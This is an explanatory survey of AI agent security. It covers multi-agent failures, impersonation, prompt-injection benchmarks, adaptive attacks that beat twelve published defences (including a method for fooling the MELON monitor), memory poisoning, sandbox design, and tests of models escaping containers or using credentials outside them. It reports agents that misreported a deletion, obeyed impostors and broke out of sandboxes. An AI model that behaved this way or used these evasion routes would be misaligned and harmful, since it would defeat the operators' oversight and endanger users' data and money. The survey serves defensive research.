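Other attempts failed. A researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, disguising them as a system update and then as text in an image, but the agent refused each time. Agents can also use the channel that spreads an attack to spread a warning. In another exchange, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy.

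### Failures without an attacker

Suppose the agent that reads an invoice misplaces a decimal point. The agent that checks it confirms that the account number is correct, and the agent that pays it sends ten times the right amount. If each of five agents does its step correctly 95% of the time, errors are independent, and no agent catches an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time. A checker that also compared amounts would improve the result, while a confusing early mistake could make later ones more likely.

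An agent can also pass on a false report of success. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only wiped its own connection to the mailbox, where the email remained. A second agent that relied on this report would have assumed the secret was safe.

Some failures came from the agents' conversations. Flux, another of the six agents, mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash identified the confusion but did not step in, and Flux took about six minutes to work it out. In a separate test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep responding to each other, and they were still doing so at least nine days later. They had used only about 60,000 tokens, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped them.

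Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) considers trading agents that read market prices set by other agents' trades. One agent's bad trade can mislead all the rest even if no agent is compromised, so a defence that finds and isolates compromised agents would not prevent this. The paper suggests circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sudden price move, and provenance for shared records.

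### Checking who sent a message

One of the *Agents of Chaos* tests shows why agents need a reliable way to identify each other and their owners. A researcher changed his display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash saw that his account ID had not changed and refused his requests. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files on his orders, and gave him administrative access.

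Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, although other platforms may not offer a stable ID. A cryptographic signature is a more general solution because it lets the recipient verify who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. It should block the interception that Agent-in-the-Middle depends on, but He and colleagues didn't test any defences. A signature also doesn't show why an agent sent a message. If a hostile email takes over the reader, the reader's request to the payer will still carry a valid signature.

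### Limiting and tracking delegated power

To avoid becoming a confused deputy, an agent can check the permissions of whoever started the task as well as its own. A payment agent would then check that the employee who started the task had authorised this payment to this account, and would not act on another agent's request alone. This requires each agent to pass on the employee's authorisation with the task.

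The PORTICO system, described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare access-control systems with isolation systems on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to say which gives more protection.

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, tracks how information moves through the whole group of agents. Before the system runs, operators label each agent, tool and database, for example by whether its source is verified and how much damage it could do. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. When an agent tries to use a tool, ordinary software compares the path leading to that call with a list of policies, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

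In the front-door case, the path ran from the search agent to the smart-lock agent to the unlocking tool. One policy forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool that can do more than minor harm, however many agents lie between them. SEAgent therefore blocked the call, even though the smart-lock agent was trusted and had permission to open the door.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% of test cases to zero. But AgentDojo tests single agents, and the front-door case is the only evidence that SEAgent stops confused-deputy attacks. Ji and colleagues measured utility on different benchmarks, so the AgentDojo result doesn't show how many of its legitimate tasks the policies would have blocked. One of the policies stops unfiltered outside information from leading to a sensitive action. If the company labelled its mailbox as a source of such information, SEAgent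 would also stop genuine payments, as David C's privilege rule does.

In a separate test on everyday tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of those that needed three or more tools and none that needed fewer. In both wrongly blocked tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The team also ran SEAgent with nine agents on travel tasks and five on mortgage tasks. These groups met slightly more of their goals than unprotected groups on travel and clearly more on mortgages. The team left out the labels and policies for these runs, so the results show that SEAgent's memory system works in a group but not how its access control would affect performance there.

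## How far can measured defence rates be trusted?

Near-zero attack success rates like SEAgent's on AgentDojo are common among published defences. The value of such a result depends on which attacks the testers tried and how much useful work the agent could still do.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each of the bank's 16 user tasks with each of its 9 attacker's goals gives 144 security cases. Across all four settings, the first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. By 2026, *AgentDojo* had more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks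 in Agentic Environments* (2026).

For each user task, the designers recorded the tool calls that a correct solution needs. The software uses this record to plant the hostile text somewhere the agent will read it, such as in the bill. Ordinary code then checks the agent's final result, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model used as a judge.

AgentDojo reports attack success as a share of security cases. It also reports benign utility, which is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack, which is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.

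An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many user tasks the agent can complete. In AgentDojo's original tests, attacks succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o and 1% against Cohere's open model Command R+. But Command R+ completed 25% of the user tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o, so the attacks may have failed because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out. Testers can use AgentDojo to check whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal when it is given as an ordinary user request.

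### When a defence works by breaking the agent

Suppose the invoice assistant completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks. With hostile emails in the mailbox, the attacker gets a payment in 40 of 100 cases. The company then installs a filter meant to stop the assistant whenever an email looks suspicious, but the filter actually stops half of all runs at random.

With the filter, attack success falls by half, from 40% to 20%, but so does benign utility, from 80% to 40%. Switching the assistant off half the time would produce the same figures, so they don't show that the filter can distinguish attacks from legitimate tasks.

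A useful defence has to reduce attack success by a larger proportion than it reduces utility. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a small classifier that read every tool result and aborted the task if it detected an injection. Attack success on GPT-4o fell from about half to 8%, while utility under attack fell from 50% to 21%. Stopping tasks at random often enough to reduce attack success to 8% would also have reduced utility to about 8%, so the classifier did pick out attacks, but it also stopped a great deal of legitimate work.

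Chu found that most published evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but not how often it blocks legitimate behaviour. Chu points out that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of normal activity.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The wording of an attack can change its success rate more than a defence does. On GPT-4o, a planted to-do note worked in 3.7% of AgentDojo's cases, while a message posing as an important request from the user worked in 47.7%. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the figure to about 58%. Success fell from 45.8% to 23.7% when the message addressed GPT-4o as Claude.

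Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add new attacks to their AgentDojo framework, but many developers instead tested their defences on the attacks that came with it or on other fixed collections. Such static tests show only whether a defence stops known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker can tailor new ones to the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, tested twelve defences by attacking each with the methods the researchers thought most likely to work. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

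| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds text to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after outside content | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95 to 99% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate classifier | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90 to 94% for the others |
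| Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The rates are not comparable across rows, because the researchers kept each defence's original type of test where they could. For Data Sentinel, for example, the figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. The gap between a defence's static and adaptive results is more informative. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

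The researchers attacked the eight defences tested on AgentDojo with an evolutionary search similar to T-MAP's, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker and at most 800 queries per case. For the other four, they trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, and this model could also read the method section of the paper describing the defence. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

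Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works, as happened with MELON. This defence runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise in the second run, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. The search got past MELON in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no description of the defence. Given a description, the model wrote texts that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

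The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text. People and the automated search both attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every combination, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

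### What the twelve results do and don't cover

The results varied with the model behind the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have had a perfect score in that test. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, so these two defences did seem to make attacks harder. Spotlighting did not reduce utility, but PIGuard lowered it from 72% to 54%. With the Protect AI classifier, attack success was 81%, higher than with no defence.

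The test conditions also favoured the attackers, who received the classifiers' confidence scores and could make hundreds of attempts. The researchers chose these conditions to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, however much effort that took. The operator of a live service might notice and block so many attempts, but an attacker who buys the same product can rehearse on a private account and send the victim only the text that worked.

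All twelve defences are designed to stop a model from being fooled or to detect that it has been. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, not prompt injection. None limits what an agent can do once fooled, so the results don't measure how well sandboxes, permission systems or memory controls work.

The researchers also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, such as CaMeL, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility. The omission is reasonable, but the study therefore includes no adaptive test of these designs. Five of its fourteen authors also worked on CaMeL, so an independent test would carry more weight.

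### One attempt and many

An outsider who wants to redirect a payment can send the company more than one email. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies the formula to the lowest and highest rates in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported (0.5% and 8.5%), and to a hypothetical agent five times as resistant as the best agent tested.

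| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing, and if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. Better resistance still helps, because it raises the average number of attempts needed from about 12 to 200, which gives the operator more time to notice.

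Real attempts are rarely independent. Some evaluations, such as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), run models at temperature zero, which makes them choose the most probable token each time. Sending the same text again will usually produce the same result, so the attacker gains little by repeating it.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99, so the average is 1%. A thousand attempts on each scenario would break only that one, but the formula predicts that they would break nearly all. Whenever success rates differ between scenarios, using the average in the formula overstates how many an attacker will break. The formula understates the number when the attacker learns from failures, because *p* then rises with each attempt.

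It is therefore better to measure success at several numbers of attempts than to calculate it. *The Attacker Moves Second* allows a rough comparison on undefended models:

| Model | One fixed attack per case | Adaptive search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The increase comes from both better attacks and more of them, and these figures can't separate the two effects. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, whereas the formula predicts that the attack success rate keeps rising towards 100%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may take more attempts to break.

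Rates per attempt also depend on who is attacking. In the human competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to fool. The contestants differed in skill, and some kept resubmitting weak attacks, both of which affect the success rate.

### Attacks that no benchmark covered

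AgentDojo starts each task afresh, so it can't show whether text that an agent reads today will affect a payment next month. Chu's survey of 116 papers published up to April 2026 found that none of the ten security benchmarks it covered tested attacks that carry over from one session to another. Developers therefore had no standard test to support a claim that a defence protected an agent's memory over several weeks.

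Chu sorted the papers into 28 categories, combining seven parts of an agent system with four time spans. The parts include the model, its memory, its tools and its communication with other agents. The harm can come immediately, later in the same session, in another session, or at a time unrelated to sessions, as when someone has trained a hidden trigger into the model or the model's behaviour drifts slowly.

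Seven of the 28 categories had no published defence. For three of these, the survey contains documented attacks:

- attacks through tools that involve a hidden trigger or slow drift
- attacks of the same kind on communication between agents
- attacks through outside software suppliers that carry over between sessions

These counts are less exact than they look. Chu classified every paper without a second reviewer and claims accuracy only to within one paper per category, so a category listed as empty might contain a defence. Chu also left out most conference talks and company reports, where some practical defences may appear. A category that contains a defence may still be unprotected, because Chu counted what each defence claimed to cover, whether or not anyone had tested that claim. The survey also contradicts itself about slow drift at the level of oversight, which it lists as covered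 by two types of defence in one place and by none in another.

Shahriar and colleagues, who reviewed a larger set of papers, also found that defences concentrate on injection and that benchmarks largely neglect the messages agents send each other.

Newer benchmarks have begun to test attacks that persist between sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), published two months after the survey, introduced MPBench, which separately measures whether hostile text gets into the agent's memory and whether the agent later retrieves it. This helps a developer see whether to control what the agent stores or what it recalls. The experiments tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both on the same model with default settings.

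*MemoryDojo* (2026) joins tasks from four fields of work into long sequences, treating each task as a new session. It plants hostile text in one tool result and follows the effects through later sessions, including those in other fields. Some sequences also contain long, harmless conversations to test whether the planted entry still has an effect when the memory holds much other material.

Both benchmarks plant specific text while the agent is in use, so they don't cover slow drift or triggers hidden in the model during training. Like AgentDojo, they also need adaptive attackers. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of memory attacks on commercial assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, found that protective prompts gave inconsistent results across models and against adaptive attacks.

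Memory defences need a measure of utility too, since an agent that stores nothing can't be poisoned. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) provides one for programming agents, although it has no attacker. Its final tasks depend on facts that the agent could have learned only in earlier sessions, such as a reviewer's rule for one part of the code. Agents with no external memory passed 21 of 180 runs, while agents with a word-for-word record of earlier events passed 82. A defence that blocked all storage would score perfectly on a poisoning benchmark but would lose about three quarters of the successful runs on tasks like these.

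## What does a tool sandbox confine, and how is it built?

The twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke were all meant to keep a model from being fooled or to detect an attack. A sandbox is built on the assumption that the agent will sooner or later run something harmful, and it limits what that can affect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure, which better training reduces, and the damage a failure could do, which a sandbox reduces.

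Suppose the company lets its invoice assistant write and run short programs, because some suppliers send spreadsheets or scans that need converting. A hostile email could then get the assistant to run a program chosen by the sender on a computer that also holds the company's accounts.

### Five boundaries

A file boundary determines which folders a program can read, change or delete. It might limit the outsider's program to the folder of this week's invoices. Otherwise, the program could bypass the assistant's tools and copy the payroll or edit the supplier records. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, offers three levels of access to a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to find where each shortcut leads before it checks the path.

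A network boundary determines which other computers a program can contact. Without one, the program can send the invoices to the outsider's server or look for other machines on the company's internal network. Converting a spreadsheet needs no connection, so the company could remove network access altogether.

A process is a running program, and it can start other processes. A process boundary keeps the confined program away from everything else on the computer, and it must also cover any program that the confined one starts. Without such a boundary, the outsider's program could tamper with the accounting software or launch a second program that keeps running after the assistant has finished.

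Limits on processor time, memory, disk space and running time protect the host from overload. They matter even without an attacker, because a faulty conversion program that never stops could freeze the accounting system. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a scoring guide for agent sandboxes, requires these limits to be imposed from outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights inside it could remove limits set there.

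Credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. If a sandboxed program can read the key to the company's bank account and send it to an outsider, the outsider can make payments from his own computer, where the sandbox has no effect.

The network and file boundaries depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without a network boundary, a compromised agent can send out any secret file it can read, and that without a file boundary, it can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

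A boundary is only useful if the confined program can't ignore it. For example, many programs follow a setting that sends their network traffic through a filter, but a hostile program can ignore the setting and connect directly. *AST* gives such arrangements 1 out of 4 for strength, however good the filter is. A boundary is stronger when the operating system refuses the request, and strongest when the sandbox doesn't contain what the request needs, such as a network connection or a key.

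### What each construction shares with the host

The computer that runs a sandbox is called the host. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory and devices, and programs request access to them through system calls. A flaw in the kernel can let a confined program escape, so the risk depends on how much of the host's kernel the program can reach.

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary process under operating-system restrictions, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. The program shares the host's kernel and can use only the host files that the rules allow.

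A container gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but still relies on the host's kernel. Rashidi cites a flaw in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes use to start containers. The flaw, since patched, let a specially built container reach the host's files.

gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls, so the container can reach much less of the host's kernel.

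A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. MicroVMs, such as Firecracker, are small virtual machines managed by as little software as possible.

WebAssembly is an instruction format for code that a runtime executes inside another program. The code can reach files or the network only through functions that the surrounding program provides. *AST* has no separate entry for WebAssembly, but warns in its closest entry, on language-level interpreters, that a memory bug in the interpreter can compromise the host.

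| Construction | Shared with the host | Start-up and overhead | Example of use | *AST* strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel and permitted files | Low; some file operations are slower | Claude Code on a developer's computer | 3 |
| Container | Kernel | Starting a container | Claude Code running unattended | 2 |
| Container with gVisor | Reduced part of the kernel | Starting a container | Running code in the claude.ai chatbot | 3 |
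| MicroVM | Hardware and a small virtual-machine manager | Starting a separate kernel | E2B's cloud sandboxes | 4 |
| WebAssembly | The surrounding program's process | Loading code into a running program | Plug-ins and short functions | 0 to 4, as an interpreter |

Anthropic ranks the start-up overhead of its own products in the same order, from a restricted process to a container to a full virtual machine. The difference matters little for one long session a day, but it adds up if every tool call gets a new sandbox.

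The plain container scores below the restricted process because the strength score reflects how easily someone can loosen a boundary later, as well as how hard it is to break out. An operator can reconfigure a running container, but nobody can weaken Seatbelt's rules once they are in force. Many containers also add kernel restrictions like Seatbelt's, which raises their score to 3.

### Why network traffic passes through a proxy

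Most agents need some network access. Sending their traffic through a proxy, a program that relays it, gives the operator one place to check it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sandboxed programs can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, so they can't alter or stop the checks. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list of approved domains. According to the product's documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the list starts empty and the user approves each new domain.

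This proxy checks only the site's name and does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. Anthropic also warns that a program may be able to disguise its real destination behind a permitted name. A company can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects each request, which could let the assistant read from a site but not post to it.

Claude Cowork had a similar weakness. An outsider reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed this because the traffic went to Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs in order to work. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain means permitting everything a program can do there. It added a proxy that accepts requests to the service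 only if they carry the token issued to that session. Anthropic had written the faulty proxy, whereas the established components, including gVisor and the virtual machines, had proved dependable.

### Keeping credentials outside

If a credential never enters the sandbox, a program inside can't steal it. Claude Code's web version applies this to git, the standard tool for sharing code. Inside the sandbox, git has only a limited credential that works with a proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the request, for example by confirming that the agent is changing only its assigned branch of the code. It then attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

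In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine instructions, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt also asked for the employee's cloud credentials, and Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences check for departures from what the user wants, but here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic says only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work in such a case.

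For the invoice assistant, a separate payment service could hold the bank key and give the sandbox a temporary token. A stolen token would stop working when the session ended, but during the session a tricked assistant could still use its token to request a payment to the wrong account.

### What Anthropic's sandboxes cover

Claude Code originally asked the user before almost every command or change. With the sandbox on, it can run commands inside the boundaries without asking. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure doesn't measure prevented harm, although fewer prompts may lead users to read the remaining ones more carefully.

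By default, sandboxed commands can change files only in the agent's working folder. They can still read most of the computer, including the files where developers usually keep credentials, unless the user blocks those locations. They also inherit any credentials stored in the settings of the program that started them.

Other defaults also favour convenience over confinement. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. If the restrictions cause a command to fail, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Administrators can switch off both behaviours.

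The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file-editing tools use a separate permission system, and when Claude Code controls the screen, it acts on the user's real desktop. A payment tool connected to the invoice assistant in the same way would also be outside the sandbox.

Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic put a full virtual machine around the agent instead of asking them to judge each command. At first the entire agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed. Anthropic then moved the loop outside, but the code that the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine. Anthropic says this change made little difference to security. It also moved locally installed tool servers outside, so administrators have to decide which of those servers to trust.

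### Separating applications from each other

A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't protect its add-ons from each other if they share one context. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with two invented ride-hailing apps. One app's description contained an instruction to add $10 to the other's fares, and in an ordinary system the model followed it.

IsolateGPT gives each app its own instance of the model and its own context. A central hub receives the user's request and chooses an app. If that app needs help from another, it sends a request in a fixed format through the hub, which asks the user for permission. In the ride-hailing test, a model instance with no app instructions compared the fares, and the attack failed.

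The IsolateGPT paper tested 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning. Up to 7.6% of the attacks could therefore succeed if users approved every request.

Isolation did not make the answers any less accurate on tasks that used apps, but it did make some tasks much slower.

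| Type of request | Number tested | Average time without isolation | Average time with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Wu and colleagues report an overhead of under 30% for about three quarters of the requests. But 62 of the 103 requests used one app or none, and those that used several took about twice as long. The invoice assistant's requests would probably be among the slower ones, because it needs a mailbox, supplier records and a bank. Model fees were 1.85 times as high on a sample of the requests. The researchers started every app from scratch each time, so the delay should be shorter in regular use.

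### Confining an agent that uses a browser

Some agents operate websites as people do, by clicking and typing. Rules for these actions are hard to write because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it, depending on the page. Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. In the experiments in *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent barred from going directly to a website found it through a search engine and clicked on the result.

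ceLLMate instead checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. However an agent goes about adding an access key to an account on the code-hosting site GitLab, the browser ends up sending the same kind of request. ceLLMate, a browser extension, intercepts each request and compares it with a policy, such as one that allows purchases only under $50.

Writing such a policy requires knowing what each request does. ceLLMate proposes that website developers publish this information in an "agent sitemap", along with policies that users can apply. A language model then chooses the policies that suit the user's task, and the best models did so with over 94% accuracy. When the model chooses wrongly, ceLLMate may block legitimate work or allow more than the task needs.

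Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate blocked the prompt injections in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, and added 7.25% to 15% to response times. It works only on sites whose requests someone has described. The researchers expect website developers to write these descriptions because they already maintain similar files, such as those listing which pages search engine crawlers may visit. ceLLMate also doesn't track why the agent made a request. If a policy lets the invoice assistant make any payment under $500, ceLLMate will allow a $400 payment to the outsider.

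### Undoing an agent's changes

Some sandboxes save a snapshot of the agent's environment so the operator can restore it after a mistake. If the assistant corrupts the supplier records, the company can restore the version saved before the task.

Saving a full copy after every step would be slow. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves only the changes to files and memory since the previous snapshot, which are usually very small. Rashidi reports that it saves and restores states in under ten milliseconds. The system is designed mainly for training and for searches in which an agent tries many alternatives from the same point, but its speed would also make it practical to take a snapshot before every risky command.

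Another system in Rashidi's survey groups an agent's actions into units that either complete fully or leave no changes. In its developers' tests, it intercepted every high-risk command and every rollback succeeded. In a related approach, YoloFS holds file changes in a staging area, where the user can correct them. Its developers had reviewed 290 public reports of misuse and found that agents often either had unrestricted access to files or constantly requested approval.

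A rollback can't reverse effects outside the sandbox. The company can restore its supplier records, but it can't recall an email or a bank transfer. Such actions need a check before the agent takes them.

### Harm through permitted tools

A sandbox does not stop an agent from doing harm through a tool it is allowed to use. If a forged invoice leads the assistant to pay the wrong account, the payment goes through the company's own payment tool, over a permitted connection and with a valid token. A stronger virtual machine would not prevent this, because the money moves outside it. *AST* makes the same point about cloud services and remote databases, which need rules about the actions themselves or read-only credentials.

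Destroying the sandbox after each task doesn't remove files from folders shared with the host, so a hostile program can leave a script there that may later run on the host. Isolation can also hide the agent from the company's security software. Corporate customers of Anthropic's Cowork asked why their security tools couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

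### A common scale for sandboxes

Developers use the word "sandbox" for anything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. In March 2026, the developer georgebuilds published *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which rates each product on seven layers to make products comparable. Five layers match the boundaries described above, with compute isolation covering the separation of processes. The other two are control over actions, such as a rule against deleting live data, and records of what the agent did.

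Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 and a granularity score from 0 to 3. Granularity is 1 for a simple on-off switch, 2 for a list of permitted items and 3 for rules that depend on the content of each request. Labels also show which systems a product runs on. The announcement gives these strength scores for E2B, a cloud service, and for Claude Code:

| Layer | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
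| Compute isolation | 4 | 3 |
| Resource limits | 4 | Not covered |
| Files | 4 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 |
| Control over actions | Not covered | 2 |
| Records | 1 | 2 |

No product that georgebuilds scored covers all seven layers well. The most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which he thinks gives a false sense of security. He recommends combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. This works only if the products work together without creating new gaps.

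The scores can also overstate how well a product confines an agent. Claude Code's scores describe what it can do when fully configured. By default, it can ask to run a failed command outside the sandbox, and *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* limits any layer with such an exception to a score of 1.

The taxonomy also uses the scores to determine whether a sandbox addresses each of seven threats. Data theft counts as addressed if files, network and credentials each score at least 2 for strength. Cowork's original design would probably have passed, since it confined files to a chosen folder, kept the user's credentials outside and sent traffic through a proxy. But an attacker could still extract files because the proxy's rules were too coarse. The granularity score would have indicated this problem, but it isn't part of the test for data theft.

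According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, most of the 26 products' scores come from documentation, and no layer covers what happens after a sandbox fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials. The project offers a program that tests a sandbox from the inside, and its results override scores based on documentation. The program can misreport some virtual machines as having no isolation, and it can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox. It also checks for a fixed list of weaknesses, so it may miss new ones that a capable agent could find.

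## Do sandboxes hold against capable models?

Whether a sandbox contains an agent depends on the model's ability to break out, its willingness to try, and how carefully people closed the sandbox. Even a model with no special skill can use a connection that somebody forgot to shut. Researchers have tested ability and willingness separately. Several incidents in 2026 then showed what agents do when a real boundary is missing or weak.

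### Escapes in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses SandboxEscapeBench to test whether a model can break out of a container. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that succeeds is still confined. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, advanced models often broke out of containers with common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest of the 18 scenarios, which AISI estimates would take an experienced security professional one to two hours. The accompanying paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, appeared in March 2026, so the results don't cover models released since.

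Success rose steadily as AISI gave the models more compute, so a test that stops early understates what a model can do with more. While AISI was building the benchmark, one model also got out by a route the designers hadn't intended. If security specialists can overlook a gap in a container they are studying closely, an ordinary developer probably will too.

Keeping software up to date is not enough to contain a capable agent. Every successful breakout in the benchmark relied on a flaw that was already public, but in July, OpenAI's agents found and used flaws that nobody had reported before. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who had expected the model GPT 5.6-Cyber to defeat an ordinary virtual machine but was still struck by how often it succeeded and by the methods it used. The tester warns that even a harmless feature, such as a display, gives the agent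 more software to attack. This is a reason to use microVMs, which leave out most such features. One tester's account doesn't establish a success rate, but it makes standard virtual machines look less dependable than their high ranking among sandbox types suggests.

### Tempting a model to leave

On 24 November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation of whether a model will leave a sandbox when it can. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, which ranged from light restrictions to full virtual machines. Anthropic put an easily found configuration mistake or publicly known flaw into each sandbox, so the results would depend on the model's choices rather than its hacking skill. Each sandbox ran inside a second one with no outside connection.

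The model receives a routine system-administration task, which in some scenarios it can't finish inside the sandbox. Something that would help, such as a file, a credential or a mock web service, is placed outside. Accompanying texts are meant to tempt the model with urgency or instructions to search thoroughly, but none of them permits it to leave. An equivalent test for the invoice assistant would be to have it convert a password-protected spreadsheet when a faulty file boundary lets it reach a document containing the password.

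Anthropic counted how often a model looked or reached outside the sandbox, how often it used what it found there, and how often no reasonable reading of the task could have allowed that use. Anthropic calls this last category misaligned use. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives a typical example, in which the agent has concluded that the task permits it to read a credential outside the sandbox and run a command with it, and does so.

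The test covered six models without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. The four most recent (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for the earlier Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

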